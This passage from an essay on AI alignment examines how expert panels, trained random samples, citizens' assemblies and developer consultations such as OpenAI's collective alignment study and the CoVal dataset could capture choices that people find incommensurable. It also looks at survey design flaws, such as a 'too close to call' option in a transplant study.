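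Wang describes a liver transplant study that stopped at about this point. Bertsimas and colleagues used historical American data to simulate hundreds of allocation policies. For each policy, they recorded the number of deaths, the differences in access between regions, the distance livers travelled, and how transplants were divided between more and less urgent patients. They could then discard any policy that another policy beat on some measures and matched on the rest. Choosing among the remaining policies involved trade-offs, and the researchers left that choice to transplant policymakers. They used expertise to predict what each policy would do, a task where expertise can be demonstrated.

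Experts who write the questions have more influence than they may seem to. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that the number of possible comparisons is infinite, so anyone who picks a few of them is assuming something about what matters. To find out whether a person values integrity, for example, a researcher has to know that it shows up in choices between telling the truth and being kind. In the heart study, clinical experts helped choose the six outcomes. A respondent who thought that parents of young children should come first had no way to express this, no matter how researchers counted her answers. Letting the public add questions before the survey begins would reduce this problem.

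Teaching the distinction carries a similar risk, because a teacher may pass on her own view of which choices are hard. Researchers could train only a random half of respondents. They could also have a follower of Raz write one version of the training and a defender of the epistemic view write another, and see whether respondents' answers differ between the two.

If the experts who check survey answers can throw out any response that seems confused, they may decide the result themselves. They should publish their rules for excluding respondents before they see any answers, and base those rules on questions with an undisputed answer, such as whether a cheaper apartment is better than an otherwise identical one.

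A developer can also ask a panel and the public the same questions and compare their answers. Suppose 80 per cent of the experts find two options incommensurable and only 20 per cent of the public do. Members of the public may be deciding on one ground, such as price, without weighing the rest, or the experts may be treating a difference as important that hardly anyone else cares about. Neither group's answer should automatically replace the other's, but the developer can use the disagreement to decide where to ask for reasons.

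### Could a sample of the public do the work instead?

Wang compares surveying a whole population with relying on a few experts, but developers could instead train a random sample of the population, much as pollsters question only a sample. If 30 per cent of 400 randomly selected people find two options incommensurable, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points. Burone and Decancq have already given brief training to a sample five times that size.

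The main risk is that people drop out. Those who left the heart study early completed about eight comparisons on average, and Zilberstein and colleagues removed them from the results. *Democratising AI Alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that people might take a basic course on AI before they participate, to make public input better informed. But people with little time or schooling are probably the least likely to finish a course.

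If 100 of the 400 participants quit and 90 of the other 300 find the options incommensurable, the share among all 400 could be from 22.5 to 47.5 per cent. Paying people for their time and keeping the training short would probably improve the estimate more than recruiting another thousand people if many of them also drop out.

A trained sample resolves the complaint about representativeness but only part of the one about legitimacy, because people outside the sample still have no say. A citizens' assembly goes further. Its members, chosen by lot, hear evidence, question experts, discuss the issue and make public recommendations. In *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down*, Tang (2025) describes how Taiwan's government turned to citizens rather than experts when AI-generated investment scams spread in 2024. Tang presents the response as a success and a model for aligning AI, with citizens deciding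 what "aligned" means. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, think democratic control is most valuable for decisions that affect whole societies. They see promise in Meta's Community Forums and in Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, which used public input to write principles for a language model. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found no other attempt to open constitutional AI to the public, and Anthropic's included only Americans.

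Assemblies are less suitable for measuring how many people find a choice hard. Discussion changes members' minds, so by the end their views represent what the public might think after the same discussion, rather than what it thinks now. Those views may be a better basis for a decision. Members are also under pressure to agree on something. *Democratising AI Alignment* proposes that citizens set priorities such as "autonomy over paternalism" and that experts turn these into technical changes, which assumes that citizens can rank the two values.

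An assembly could instead report that neither option is better and recommend what an AI system should do in such cases. For example, a personal assistant could leave the choice to the user, and an allocation system could draw lots. Members could answer privately before and after the discussion, to show how many still found the choice hard even if they agreed in public.

### What have AI developers asked the public?

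In the best-documented recent consultation, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to each review between five and 20 chatbot requests on sensitive subjects (*Collective alignment*, 2025). For each request, they ranked four possible answers and explained their ranking. OpenAI then had a language model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, and compared the two sets of rankings.

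People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The agreement rate may be inflated, because the language model had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably affected how it read the rules. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all of them had to be able to read English, so the sample didn't represent the world's population.

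The consultation let people influence the changes, but OpenAI made the decisions. Its staff and a language model drafted changes based on the participants' answers, and an internal review adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants, and it acknowledges that a process with so many automated parts may not provide enough legitimacy. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) repeats the aim of AI that more people can "help shape", which is a weaker promise than a vote. If people should have a say in decisions that bind them, this kind of consultation is better than asking nobody.

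OpenAI's participants judged each request on its own, without weighing one principle against another. OpenAI gives the example of people who would allow erotica without having considered children's safety. Most incommensurability probably arises in trade-offs between principles, so a survey that leaves them out will find little of it.

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released another part of the same study, which does record some of the reasons behind the rankings. Participants rated statements about what a good answer should do, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could write their own. The full dataset has about 15,000 statements on 986 requests, and some of the statements conflict. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, one statement is that the chatbot should avoid religious commentary, and another is that it should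 explain the Islamic context.

Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version of their dataset, which for most requests keeps four highly rated statements that don't conflict. They warn that it often reflects the dominant views among the participants. It also removes the conflicts that could reveal a hard choice. Someone who rates two statements 9 when no single answer can satisfy both may find the possible answers incommensurable, and only the full dataset preserves this evidence. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) notes that modelling each annotator separately can recover minority views that disappear in a majority vote, and people who find a choice hard may be one of those minorities.

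To test the statements, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people rank new answers to 140 of the requests. A little over 60 per cent of the time, people preferred the answer that scored higher on the statements. Some of the remaining cases must reflect disagreement between people, but participants who found two answers incommensurable could only rank them or call them tied.

None of these projects gave people a separate way to report that options could not be ranked:

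| Project | Who answered | What they did | Closest answer to "I cannot rank these" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Ranked four chatbot answers | A written comment |
| Hitzig and colleagues, follow-up test | 982 people | Ranked three chatbot answers | A tie |
| Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale | 1,500 people in 75 countries | Described how AI should behave | Their own words |
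| Zilberstein and colleagues | 26 people from academic communities | Compared two sets of transplant results | "Too close to call" |

The heart study came nearest. Zilberstein and colleagues took "too close to call" to mean that the two sets of results were equally good, though they accept that it may not always mean this. In a final test of ten questions each, participants gave this answer 12 times out of 260.

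The wording "too close to call" also fits some hard choices badly. In one comparison from the survey, the second option has 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list than the first, but 55 fewer transplants for patients from disadvantaged communities. Someone who can't weigh those deaths against that unfairness probably wouldn't describe the options as close, but no other button lets her avoid choosing. A follow-up question about why she pressed it would have taken only a few seconds.
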